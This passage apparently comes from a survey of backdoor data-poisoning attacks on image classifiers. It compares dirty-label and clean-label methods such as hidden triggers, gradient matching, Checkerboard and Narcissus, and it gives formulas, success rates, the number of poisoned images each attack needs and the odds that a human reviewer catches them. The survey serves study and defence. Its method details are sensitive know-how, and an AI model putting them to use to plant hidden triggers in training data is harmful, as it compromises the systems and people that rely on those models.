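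The attacker's 57 images are only about 0.01% of the collection, but they would make up roughly a tenth of the pictures labeled with an average person's name, since the average person has about 470. In every pass through the data, the trainer drew 90 pictures of each person to stop people with many pictures from dominating, so adding more pictures of other people would not have diluted the attacker's share of the target's 90.

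The researchers also tested real glasses. Five friends posed from five angles in a pair of sunglasses and again in a pair of reading glasses. To test each person, the researchers added the photographs of the other four to the training set, along with some faces that had the glasses pasted on. With 40 of these images, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photograph of two of the five people. Even with 200 images, they failed in some photographs of the other three. The reading glasses were less effective, but with 80 images they triggered the backdoor in at least one photograph of each person. Five photographs per person are too few for a reliable success rate, but the altered training images never included the person being tested, so the network had learned something about the glasses and not just the faces.

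### The same poison on a different network

The attacker in these experiments used no information about DeepID, so the same altered images could go to any trainer. The researchers also tested the images on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network whose first 37 layers were already trained on clean photographs. They trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. The table gives the smallest number of altered images they reported for a success rate of about 90% or more.

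| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph with slight noise | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| Random dots, blended | 115 (97%) | 11 (99.9%) |
| Cartoon cat, blended | 230 (96%) | 1,154 (93%) |
| Purple sunglasses, solid in training | 57 (about 90%) | 230 (93%) |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 (over 90%) | 1,154 (95%) |

Every attack worked on both networks, which supports the idea that a poisoner does not need to know the model. However, the number of images needed varied a great deal. On VGG-Face, the faint sunglasses needed about twenty times as many images as on the other network, while the random dots needed only a tenth as many. An attacker who does not know the network cannot predict whether a trigger will need more images or fewer, so they would have to supply more than necessary or accept a real chance of failure.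 *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) found that ordinary triggers weaken on vision mixture-of-experts models, which send different patches of a picture to different parts of the network and often discard some patches.

### When the contributor holds only part of the data

Trainers often combine data from several sources, and a contributor to one source may have images quite unlike the rest. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied three versions of this problem in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*. Their attacker knows the class names but nothing about the model or its training.

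A number-constrained attacker has the same mix of pictures as the trainer, but fewer of them. A class-constrained attacker has pictures from only some of the classes. A domain-constrained attacker has pictures of the right classes from a different source. In one experiment, the attacker altered ImageNet photographs, while the trainer's other data and the test images came from CIFAR-10. The attacks succeeded less often in all three settings as the constraint became tighter.

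Limiting the number of images an attacker can alter is the mildest constraint, because the altered images still resemble those on which the attacker will later use the trigger. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, gave an attacker access to part of the CIFAR-10 training set and let them alter a tenth of the images in that part. A patch trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time when the attacker had access to 10% of the training set and altered 500 images, and 97.2% of the time when they had access to 1% and altered 50.

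Class and domain constraints add another problem, which Li and colleagues call entanglement. Suppose all the altered images are frogs with a patch, labelled "fish". The network might learn that the patch means "fish", as the attacker wants, but it might also learn that a frog with a patch means "fish". Although both rules fit the training data, the second works less well on a dog with a patch because the image contains no frog. In the domain-constrained setting, the network can similarly tie the trigger to the general look of the attacker's photographs, which the test images lack.

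In one set of experiments, the attacker altered 5% of the 1,050 training images in a satellite dataset with 21 classes. When the altered images came from a single non-target class instead of all classes, the success rate of a patch trigger fell from 91.6% to 69.2%, and that of a blended trigger fell from 79.8% to 32.9%. Li and colleagues argue that the blended trigger suffers more because it is itself an ordinary picture, and so is easier to confuse with the real content.

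Their remedy uses CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million examples to match pictures with captions. The first part makes small changes to each altered image so that CLIP can no longer identify its class, which leaves the victim's network less real content to associate with the trigger. The second part designs a trigger to which CLIP responds strongly. One such trigger pushes CLIP towards the target class on any image. Another makes CLIP represent different triggered images similarly, and each one differently from its original. In the number-constrained setting on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, these two triggers reached 98.4% and 98.8% success, compared with 87.8% for a patch and 82.5% for a blended picture. The attacker altered 750 images, or 1.5% of the training set.

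Hiding the real content, the first part of the remedy, also tests whether entanglement causes the losses. If it does, hiding the content should help an attacker with one class more than an attacker with all of them. On the satellite images, ordinary CLIP slightly lowered the patch trigger's success with one class, from 69.2% to 66.1%. A version of CLIP trained further on satellite images raised it to 83.7% and narrowed the gap between the two attackers from 22 points to about 12 for the patch, and from 47 to 38 for the blended trigger. Entanglement therefore looks like part of the cause, but much of the gap remains, either because the remedy hides the content imperfectly or because something else is involved.

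With 1,000 altered images on CIFAR-10, an attacker who had only ImageNet photographs from many classes did better than one who had real CIFAR-10 images from a single class. A lack of similar data alone does not easily explain this difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of the altered images matters as well as their number.

### Which images to alter

*Diversity Matters* turns this observation into a method for an attacker who can see the whole clean training set but knows nothing about the victim's model. A public pretrained network (an encoder) converts each image outside the target class into a list of numbers $h_i$, so that similar images get similar lists. The attacker then looks for a small set $S$ that represents all $n$ candidates well, meaning that the average distance from a candidate to its nearest chosen image is small:

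$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{s \in S}\lVert h_i - h_s\rVert^2$$

Finding the best set would take too long, so the method approximates it by dividing the candidates into as many groups as there are images to alter and taking the most central image from each. The choice does not depend on the trigger, and the attacker does not have to train a surrogate model. The table compares the method with random choice for the same number of altered images, with results averaged over five runs. Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette are reduced versions of ImageNet.

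| Dataset | Trigger | Altered images | Share of training set | Success, random choice | Success, coverage-based choice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 20 | 0.04% | 81.2% | 98.3% | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 20 | 0.04% | 87.3% | 96.4% | 9.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 150 | 0.15% | 83.8% | 93.8% | 10.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 100 | 0.10% | 93.3% | 98.2% | 4.9 |
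| Imagenette | Patch | 23 | 0.25% | 68.3% | 96.1% | 27.8 |
| Imagenette | Blended | 94 | 1.00% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 8.7 |

The average gain is 12.9 points. It is largest on Imagenette with a patch, where random choice was least reliable, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs, compared with less than 2 for the coverage-based method. Part of the benefit is therefore a lower risk of an unlucky selection. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of a model without a backdoor in every case.

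On CIFAR-10 with a patch, the mix of classes accounts for only about 6 of the 17 points by which the coverage-based method beats ordinary random choice. The rest depends on which images the attacker picks within each class. The researchers measured this by choosing images at random but with the same number from each class as the method had picked, which scored 11 points below the full method. Picking unusual images works poorly, however. A variant that tried to leave no candidate far from a chosen image spent some of its 20 choices on outliers and succeeded only about 51% of the time.

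The same 20 images also worked against other models. Success was about 97% and 99% on two other convolutional networks and 90% on a small transformer, which has a different type of design. When the trainer used another common optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, success was between 86% and 92%. These differences are modest next to the tenfold and twentyfold changes in the face-recognition experiments, but the two results are not directly comparable because here the researchers fixed the number of images and measured success.

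He et al. instead choose images that will be hard for a defence to find once altered. Their attacker trains a surrogate model on the clean training set and selects images for which the model's probabilities for the true class and the target class are nearly equal. These images already lie near the target class in feature space, so they stand out less after the attacker relabels them.

Altering borderline images instead of random ones weakens the attack when there is no defence. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 altered, or 100 images, the success rate with a patch fell from 99.9% for random images to 93.6% for borderline ones. With a blended trigger, it fell from 89.7% to 86.5%. A possible explanation, based on a simple geometric model in the paper, is that an altered example close to the target class is less of an outlier but also moves the boundary between the classes less. Against four automatic defences,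 the patch succeeded more often with borderline images (20% to 31%) than with random ones (0.4% to 16.8%), though the defences still stopped most of the attack.

One method selects more typical images and the other more ambiguous ones. *Diversity Matters* compares its method with six others, but not with the borderline method. Even so, the figures suggest that selection can raise success when random choice leaves room for improvement. With a patch and 100 altered images, random choice already reached 99.9% success, but with 20 images it reached only 81%.

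Both methods also assume an attacker who can see the full clean training set. This assumption fits someone who republishes a public dataset, but not the insider at the face-recognition company, who saw none of the other pictures. A contributor with a few hundred images could still choose the most varied of them, but the table's CIFAR-10 gains come from choosing among tens of thousands.

### A plain baseline

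Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, repeated the stamp-and-relabel attack without these refinements. They used 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a small white square as the trigger. They tested three classical, non-neural models: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both separate classes with flat boundaries, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the images, chosen at random from outside the target class.

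| Share of training set altered | Altered images | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, Fashion-MNIST | Largest fall in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 98.6–100% | 96.7–99.3% | 0.7 points |
| 10% | 800 | 98.9–100% | 98.8–100% | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 1,600 | 98.8–100% | 98.7–100% | 3.3 points |

The attack was already almost as successful as it could be with 5% of the images altered, so altering four times as many added very little. Khan and Abusaqer ran every condition with one fixed random seed and tested on 2,000 images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The results for the two linear models also fit the theory of Manoj and Blum, since the corners of MNIST images are almost always black.

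This baseline confirms that the basic attack is easy to reproduce and does not depend on deep networks. It provides little evidence about attacks that poison very few images, because its lowest poison rate is 5%, which is 125 times the 0.04% that *Diversity Matters* used on CIFAR-10.

### What a reviewer would see

In all these experiments, the attacker's labels went into training without anyone checking them. The experiments show that the attack is feasible on benchmark data, but a real trainer might look at some of the images. A faint trigger would then not help the attacker much, because the image would still have a visibly wrong label, such as a colleague's name on a stranger's face.

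A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a reviewer checks a random share $q$ of the pictures and recognises every wrong label, the chance of finding at least one of $B$ altered images is about

$$1-(1-q)^B$$

Checking 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means $q = 0.02$. The reviewer would then have an 87% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered images, but only a 33% chance if there were 20. Better selection therefore also helps the attacker against human reviewers, because it allows a smaller attack. But the altered images all carry the target label, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 images from each class in turn would see a fifth of the target class and have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 20. In the face-recognition case, where about a tenth of the pictures labeled as the target would show other people, a reviewer who looked at 20 of those pictures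 would have about a 90% chance of seeing someone else.

Human reviewers miss some errors, and they may take a single wrong label for an honest mistake. Borderline images might also be harder to catch if they look ambiguous to people as well as to a network, but He and colleagues measured detection only by software.

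## Experiments with providers who can change images but not labels

A data provider who keeps the labels correct gives a reviewer much less to find, but has a harder attack to carry out. A reviewer can spot a stranger's face under a colleague's name, whereas a picture of a bird labelled "bird" looks right even if somebody has added a faint pattern to it. Researchers have tried several ways to overcome the difficulty of attacking with correct labels. Some depend on the victim's network far more than others, which allows a fairly direct comparison of white-box and black-box poisoning.

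### Why correct labels weaken the trigger

A clean-label attack puts the trigger on correctly labelled images, whose real features already predict the label. A network can learn the label "bird" from wings and beaks, so the trigger adds almost nothing. If the attacker could also change labels, they could put the trigger on a truck labelled "bird", where it would be the only clue to the label.

The arithmetic of training shows how large the difference is. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the push that a training image gives to the score of its labelled class $t$ is

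$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_t} = 1 - p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network currently gives to that class. If the network already recognises a bird with 98% probability, the push is 0.02. If it gives a truck labelled "bird" a 2% probability of being a bird, the push is 0.98, or 49 times as strong. A trigger in the image can gain from this push only while it lasts. On an ordinary bird, that means early in training, before the network has learned what birds look like.

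Turner and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by stamping a fully visible trigger on images from the target class only. When they altered 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes. An attack with wrong labels had needed about 75 images.

### A faint signal in many images

*A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes an attack that alters a large part of the target class without suppressing the natural features that compete with the added signal. The attacker knows nothing about the network and adds the same faint signal to each chosen image. For handwritten digits, the signal is a background that brightens gradually from one side to the other. People hardly notice it, but a network can detect it easily because the original backgrounds are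 almost uniformly dark.

The attacker has to alter enough images of a class for the network to learn the signal, but not so many that the network relies on it and stops recognising members of the class that lack it. When Turner and colleagues altered all 5,000 images of a class, the network misclassified every unaltered test image from that class.

The table shows the attack success rate on MNIST for four target digits. The first figure in each cell is for a test signal as strong as the training signal, and the second is for one about 2.7 times as strong.

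| Share of target class altered | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77%, 93% | 23%, 44% | 28%, 55% | 67%, 89% |
| 30% | 71%, 92% | 67%, 90% | 49%, 87% | 73%, 92% |
| 40% | 85%, 97% | 69%, 92% | 70%, 90% | 91%, 99% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97%. These attacks altered between 1,200 and 2,400 of the about 6,000 training images in an MNIST class. The attacks' success rate dropped quickly when less than 20% of the class was altered.

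German traffic signs were harder to attack, because a smooth gradient disappears among the details of a photograph. Barni and colleagues used faint stripes instead and altered 20% of the target class, or about 200 images. Depending on the target sign, the average success rate ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest test signal and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. Altering more images barely raised it. The averages cover only the seven of 15 source classes on which the attack worked best, so the success rate for signs in general must be lower.

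Barni and colleagues conclude that an attacker who keeps the labels correct must alter a share of images ten times as large as one who changes them, because earlier label-changing attacks needed only 1% to 4%. They don't say what those percentages are shares of. If they are shares of the whole training set, the gap mostly disappears, since 20% of one digit class is only 2% of MNIST. Turner and colleagues count images in a single setup, so their comparison is better evidence that keeping the labels correct requires altering more images.

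### Images that are hard to recognise

The alternative that Turner and colleagues developed is to weaken the natural features. If the network cannot easily tell that a picture shows a bird, $p_t$ stays low and the trigger keeps receiving a strong push. They altered images in two ways before adding the trigger. One used a generative network to blend each picture part of the way towards another class. The other used an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that makes a classifier as wrong as possible:

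$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird. The attacker has trained the classifier $f_\theta$ separately, since the victim's network does not exist yet.

With perturbations, 75 altered images gave more than 50% success for half of the target classes, and clean accuracy did not noticeably change. Blending worked less well. Turner and colleagues suggest that blended pictures are blurry and have few clear features, so a network can fit them with a weak link between trigger and class, which then fails on a sharp photograph of a truck. In their account, perturbed pictures make the network learn a stronger link because it has to outweigh features of a wrong class. Adding a little random noise generally helped the attack, but adding enough to destroy the picture's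 features ruined it, which supports this explanation.

They also checked the mechanism directly by tracking the loss on the altered images during training. With the trigger present, the network fitted these images about as well as any others, and often better. When the researchers removed the trigger, the loss stayed high until the end of training, even though the network classified ordinary pictures well, so it was recognising the altered images by the trigger.

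A reviewer would still notice a black-and-white pattern in the corner, so Turner and colleagues tried a much fainter one. It failed with 75 altered training images but worked with 300. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of test images, using a full-strength version on those images raised success to nearly 100%.

Turner and colleagues tested a weaker attacker who does not know the victim's architecture. This attacker computed the perturbations on a VGG network, chosen because its design differs greatly from the victim's ResNet, and trained it on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes but different images. They report the result only as a graph and describe the attack as weaker than the white-box version but still much stronger than the plain trigger, so it still works when both the architecture and the data differ.

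### Altered images that never contain the trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, found a way to avoid the competition, but it needs far more knowledge. They consider a trainer who downloads a network already trained on ImageNet, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer. The frozen part, called a feature extractor, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and the last layer sees nothing else. The attacker takes a picture $b$ from the target class and a picture $s$ from the source class, and looks for an altered image $z$ that solves

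$$\min_z \lVert h(z) - h(T(s))\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - b\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The image $z$ looks like $b$ to a person and is correctly labeled, but its last-layer features resemble those of a source image with the trigger, so in feature space the label is in effect wrong. The trigger never appears in the training data.

The attack worked about as well as an ordinary dirty-label one, as it should if that description is right. In tests with pairs of ImageNet classes, Saha and colleagues added 100 altered images to 800 clean ones from the target class, about 6% of the two-class training set. Accuracy on triggered source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. In the same setup, the dirty-label attack, which stamps and relabels images, reduced it to 42.4%.

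A classifier with only two classes is easy to attack because every mistake counts as a success. With 20 classes and 400 altered images, the trigger made the classifier assign 69% of images from one source class to the target class, but only 31% when the attacker tried to move images from any class. On a 1,000-class network, attacks on one source class succeeded 36% of the time with 400 altered images and 63% of the time with 1,000 altered images.

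The attack depends on $h$ staying as the attacker knew it. In one test, Saha and colleagues built the altered images using an earlier layer of the network and let the trainer retrain either one layer or three. Accuracy on triggered images was 50% with one retrained layer and 65% with three, so retraining more layers weakened the attack even though most of the network remained frozen.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, extended the hidden trigger to networks that the victim trains from scratch, where no fixed $h$ exists. Their method works on gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. The attacker first trains a surrogate model and computes $g_{\text{adv}}$, the gradient from training it to call triggered dogs "cat". The attacker then adjusts some correctly labelled cat pictures until their own combined gradient, $g_{\text{train}}$, points the same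 way, by minimising

$$A = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

When $A$ is near zero, training normally on these cats also teaches the network the backdoor. Two additional steps strengthened the attack. The attacker alters the images with the largest gradients, and periodically retrains the surrogate because the altered images change what a network learns. With neither step, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10. Each step alone raised the success rate to around 60%, and both together raised it to 85%.

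That result took 500 altered images, which is 1% of the training set and a tenth of the target class, with no pixel value changing by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. With 50 images, the success rate was 25%. Halving the permitted change cut success from 85% to 37%. On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training images, or about 640 pictures, roughly half of an average class. They reached 44% and 41% on two architectures, while clean accuracy fell by two to three points. The attacker trains the surrogate on the victim's own clean training set, so even the black-box version assumes complete knowledge of the data.

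### What an unfamiliar victim costs the attacker

Each of these groups chose its own networks, training methods and trigger sizes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests on several attacks, including those of Turner and colleagues and of Saha and colleagues. They started close to the original setups on CIFAR-10 and then changed one thing at a time. They ran most tests 100 times, randomly choosing the test image and the images to alter each time, so the standard error of the attack's success rate is up to five percentage points.

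| Setup | Hard-to-recognise images (500 altered) | Hidden trigger (800 altered) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 86% | 69% |
| Victim is a ResNet-18 | 80% | 18% |
| Victim's architecture differs from the attacker's | 86% | 2% |
| Standard training with random crops and flips | 1% | 11% |
| Pixel values change by at most 8 | 10% | 59% |

The hidden trigger has almost no effect on an unfamiliar architecture, as its mechanism would suggest, but the attacker's lack of knowledge explains only part of the fall from 69%. The 18% and 2% figures are both for ResNet-18 victims, and the attacker apparently knew the architecture only in the first case. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from ResNet-18 being harder to attack than the older AlexNet used in the original setup.

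Architecture mattered little for the attack with hard-to-recognise images. Schwarzschild and colleagues count its 86% as a black-box result because the attacker used a ResNet-18 and the victim used a narrower ResNet. Switching between two ResNets is a milder test than the VGG experiment, but the results agree.

The attack's success rate fell to 1% under standard training when Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it with the trigger in a single corner. Turner and colleagues had already found that random crops and flips defeat that design, so the result is not evidence against their four-corner version. It does show how much less effective an attack can be when the attacker guesses the architecture correctly but not the training procedure.

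Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the percentage of altered images at 1%. The attack with hard-to-recognise images succeeded 92% of the time with 500 altered images in 50,000, but only 4% with 200 in 20,000. Reporting only the percentage of altered images can therefore be very misleading.

They proposed a common benchmark for future comparisons, with small pixel changes, a small patch as the trigger, and 500 altered images when the victim trains on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The attacker has a ResNet-18, and the victims are a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11. Neither backdoor attack succeeded more than 4% of the time against any of the three, so knowing the architecture did not help. In a second version, the trainer retrained only the last layer of a network that had learned from a different dataset. The paper's two results tables give different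 figures for this version, but in both, these attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, whether or not the attacker had the victim's network.

One attack that did work in the from-scratch benchmark worked clearly better for the white-box attacker. It matches gradients, like the method of Souri and colleagues, but aims to get one particular picture misclassified without a trigger. It succeeded 45% of the time on the known ResNet-18, 25% on the MobileNetV2 and 8% on the VGG11.

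Souri and colleagues found a similar loss for their backdoor and a partial remedy. The table shows success on CIFAR-10 with 500 altered images.

| Attacker's surrogate models | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim | 85% | 73% | 75% |
| One ResNet-18 | As above | 29% | 32% |
| Mixture without the victim's architecture | 63% | 42% | 55% |
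| Mixture with the victim's architecture | 68% | 67% | 85% |

With a single ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the attack's success rate fell by more than half when the victim had a different architecture. Using surrogates with several architectures at once recovered much of that loss, probably because changes that work on all of them rely less on the quirks of any one. Success also depends on which architecture is the surrogate and which is the victim, since images altered using a VGG11 succeeded 57% of the time on a ResNet-18. These comparisons are approximate because the mixtures skipped the retraining step, and the mixture with the victim's architecture contained six models instead of four. Still, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can recover much of the lost success rate by training more surrogates, if they have the data.

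Trainers may also add pictures from a generative model to their training sets. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that existing clean-label attacks lose much of their effect on such pictures.

### Vision transformers

The experiments described so far all attacked convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to learn which patches to combine. In *MEGATRON*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) designed a clean-label attack on vision transformers. The attacker trains a surrogate transformer and shapes the trigger so that triggered images produce attention patterns like those of the target class, with more weight on the area around the trigger. The attacker then hides the trigger in correctly labelled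 pictures, much as Saha and colleagues did.

The surrogate was always a ViT-base model, and the victim models had other designs. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 96% of triggered source images with a DeiT victim, 88% with a CaiT and 81% with a ViT-small. On three other datasets, it succeeded on 79% to 96%. The attack's success depended largely on shaping the trigger, since a random trigger succeeded on only 52% of the images on CIFAR-10.

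These losses are much smaller than those of Souri and colleagues with one surrogate, but the test is also easier because attacker and victim both use vision transformers. The surrogate reached 97.7% clean accuracy after only seven passes through CIFAR-10, which suggests that it started from pretrained weights. If the victims did too, they may have resembled the surrogate more than their names imply. The attack also needs many altered images. Success was 78% when they made up 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. Reaching 94% required 10%, or 5,000 images, which is as many as the whole target class contains.

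### A trigger that needs no surrogate

The attacker in *Checkerboard* looks for a pattern $\delta$ that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation between images. With trigger strength $\alpha$, the measure is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. The measure is large when images rarely vary in the direction of $\delta$, which is the same principle that Wang and colleagues proved for Gaussian data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so under a simple model of that similarity the best pattern is one in which every pixel differs from its neighbours, a checkerboard.

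This faint pattern reached 95.7% success on a ResNet-18 with 20 altered images from CIFAR-10, or 0.04% of the training set. The average over all ten target classes was 93.0%. A single altered image gave 74%. Success depended strongly on the shape of the pattern. Random noise under the same limit scored 0.6%, and a checkerboard with squares twice as wide scored 34%. A pattern calculated from the entire training set did no better, at 93.5%, so the attacker gained nothing from knowing the data.

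With the same number of poisoned images, the attacks of Turner, Barni and Souri and their colleagues each scored below 1%, even though those that need a surrogate model had one with the victim's architecture. Their designers had used hundreds of images, so the comparison shows that these attacks need more images, not that they never work. The figures from 2019 to 2021 are therefore no longer a good guide to how many images a clean-label attack needs.

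The pattern does not come from a model, so there is no surrogate that could fail to match the victim, but the attack's success rate still varies with the victim model. It was between 89% and 99% on four convolutional networks, but only 50% and 36% on two transformers trained from scratch. With 100 altered images, the rates on the transformers rose to 76% and 54%. The small dataset may explain the lower rates more than the architecture does, because these transformers also learned the ordinary task less well. When the trainer started from pretrained networks and used larger photographs, the success rate was 79% on a transformer, close to the 82% and 85% on two convolutional networks.

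Those larger photographs came from 100 ImageNet classes, where the attack needed 520 altered images. These made up only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. With 460 altered images, the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 fell from 84% to 59%.

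## Experiments with providers who hold data from one class only

Most clean-label attackers described so far could see the whole training set, even when they did not know the victim's architecture. A user who submits photographs of their own face sees only those photographs. *Wicked Oddities* adds the example of a supplier who provides all the pictures of a plant species that grows only in their region. Someone who broke into that supplier's storage would be in the same position. These attackers know nothing about the network or its training and have no images from the trainer's other classes.

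A provider who holds data from only one class can make only that class the backdoor's target, because the altered images keep their correct labels. In a door-entry system, a dishonest employee could use such a backdoor to let strangers in under the employee's own name, but not to pass as a colleague.

### A trigger that makes images more typical

The designers of most earlier attacks chose a trigger first and then looked for ways to make a network learn it. In Narcissus, the attack that Zeng and colleagues designed, the attacker calculates the trigger from the target class. They look for one small pattern $\delta$ that makes a surrogate model $f_{\text{sur}}$ more confident about every image in that class:

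$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class images and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to any pixel. Narcissus minimises this loss, so that the surrogate classifies every bird as a bird with more confidence, whereas the adversarial perturbations of Turner and colleagues maximise it to make birds hard to recognise. The attacker adds the pattern to a few correctly labelled bird images and later to an image of, say, a truck, which the victim's model should then classify as a bird.

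The attacker first trains the surrogate on public images from other classes, which teaches it general visual features, and then trains it briefly on the target class. The first stage alone gave 85.9% success on CIFAR-10, and adding the second raised this to 97.4%. A longer second stage lowered it to between 84% and 86%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an overtrained surrogate is already almost certain about the target-class images, so the search for a trigger can improve little.

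These tests also suggest that 97.4% is somewhat optimistic. Zeng and colleagues tried 20 combinations of training length and search length and adopted the best one as their default. Success rates ranged from 70.6% to 97.4%, with an average of 87%. A real attacker could not compare the combinations on the victim's model and would have to practise on substitutes.

### Results with 3 to 50 images

The attack on CIFAR-10 used public images from Tiny-ImageNet. The attack on PubFig (12,454 photographs of 83 public figures) used images from the celebrity collection CelebA, and the attack on Tiny-ImageNet used images from Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects. Zeng and colleagues state that the public images and the victim's data shared no classes. However, Tiny-ImageNet has a bullfrog class and CIFAR-10 has a frog class, so the classes in that experiment overlapped unless the researchers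 removed such cases.

The table gives attack success rates for the same number of altered images. The victim was a ResNet-18, and so was every surrogate.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 images | PubFig, 3 images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | Correct | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |
| Patch | Correct | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Blended picture | Correct | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
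| Hard-to-recognise images (Turner and colleagues) | Correct | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues), one source class | Correct | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Matched gradients (Souri and colleagues), one source class | Correct | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| Patch | Wrong | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blended picture | Wrong | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |

Narcissus beat even the dirty-label attacks, and unlike the last three clean-label attacks in the table, it does not require images from every class. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data. Models trained on clean data classified at most 0.44% of triggered images as the target class, so the trigger has little effect unless the victim trains on it.

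As in the *Checkerboard* comparison, the older clean-label attacks were tested with far fewer altered images than their designers had used. With so few images, small differences in setup can matter a lot. On Tiny-ImageNet, the blended dirty-label attack scored 0.47% here with 50 images, whereas *Diversity Matters* reports 93% for a similar attack with 100 randomly chosen images.

The three attacks also altered very different shares of the target class, which is the relevant measure for someone who supplies only that class. The 25 birds are 0.5% of their class, the 3 photographs are about 2% of an average person's pictures in PubFig, and the 50 bullfrogs are 10% of their class. Zeng and colleagues suggest that three photographs may have been enough for PubFig because faces vary less than other objects and larger pictures leave more room for a trigger.

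The older clean-label attacks worked when the attacker altered more images. With 70% of the bird class altered, the patch, the blended picture and the hard-to-recognise images all passed 90% success on CIFAR-10. But accuracy on ordinary birds fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, so a trainer who compared the classes would have reason to be suspicious. Turner and colleagues had succeeded with far fewer images, possibly because of differences in training such as random cropping. Narcissus left accuracy on ordinary birds almost unchanged.

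### Victims with a different architecture

Zeng and colleagues also tried every pairing of three architectures on CIFAR-10, again with 25 altered images.

| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | GoogLeNet surrogate | EfficientNet-B0 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 82.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, knowing the victim's architecture gave the attacker no consistent advantage. Against an EfficientNet, a surrogate of the same type did worse than either of the other two. This is some of the strongest evidence that a clean-label attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model, although all three networks tested were convolutional. By contrast, the success rate of Souri and colleagues' gradient-matching attack fell by more than half when the attacker used a single ResNet-18 surrogate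 and the victim used a different architecture. Of Zeng and colleagues' three networks, GoogLeNet was the best surrogate and had the highest clean accuracy, so they advise choosing a surrogate that performs well on the task, but three networks are too few to establish that rule.

Narcissus attributes the result to the direction of its trigger, which points towards the interior of the target class. That direction depends mainly on where the target-class images cluster, which different networks should learn in similar ways. An ordinary adversarial perturbation instead moves an image across the boundary between two classes, and the position of that boundary depends on the network and on all the other classes.

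The explanation is plausible, but other evidence suggests that pointing into the class is only part of why the trigger works. The finely alternating pattern in *Checkerboard* is unrelated to any class, yet it worked about as well with 20 images, and Zeng and colleagues found a lot of fine detail in the Narcissus trigger too. When they allowed only smooth patterns, the attack reached 90.3% but used 400 altered images instead of 25. Some of the original trigger's strength may therefore come from how unusual it looks.

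### The magnified trigger and later reruns

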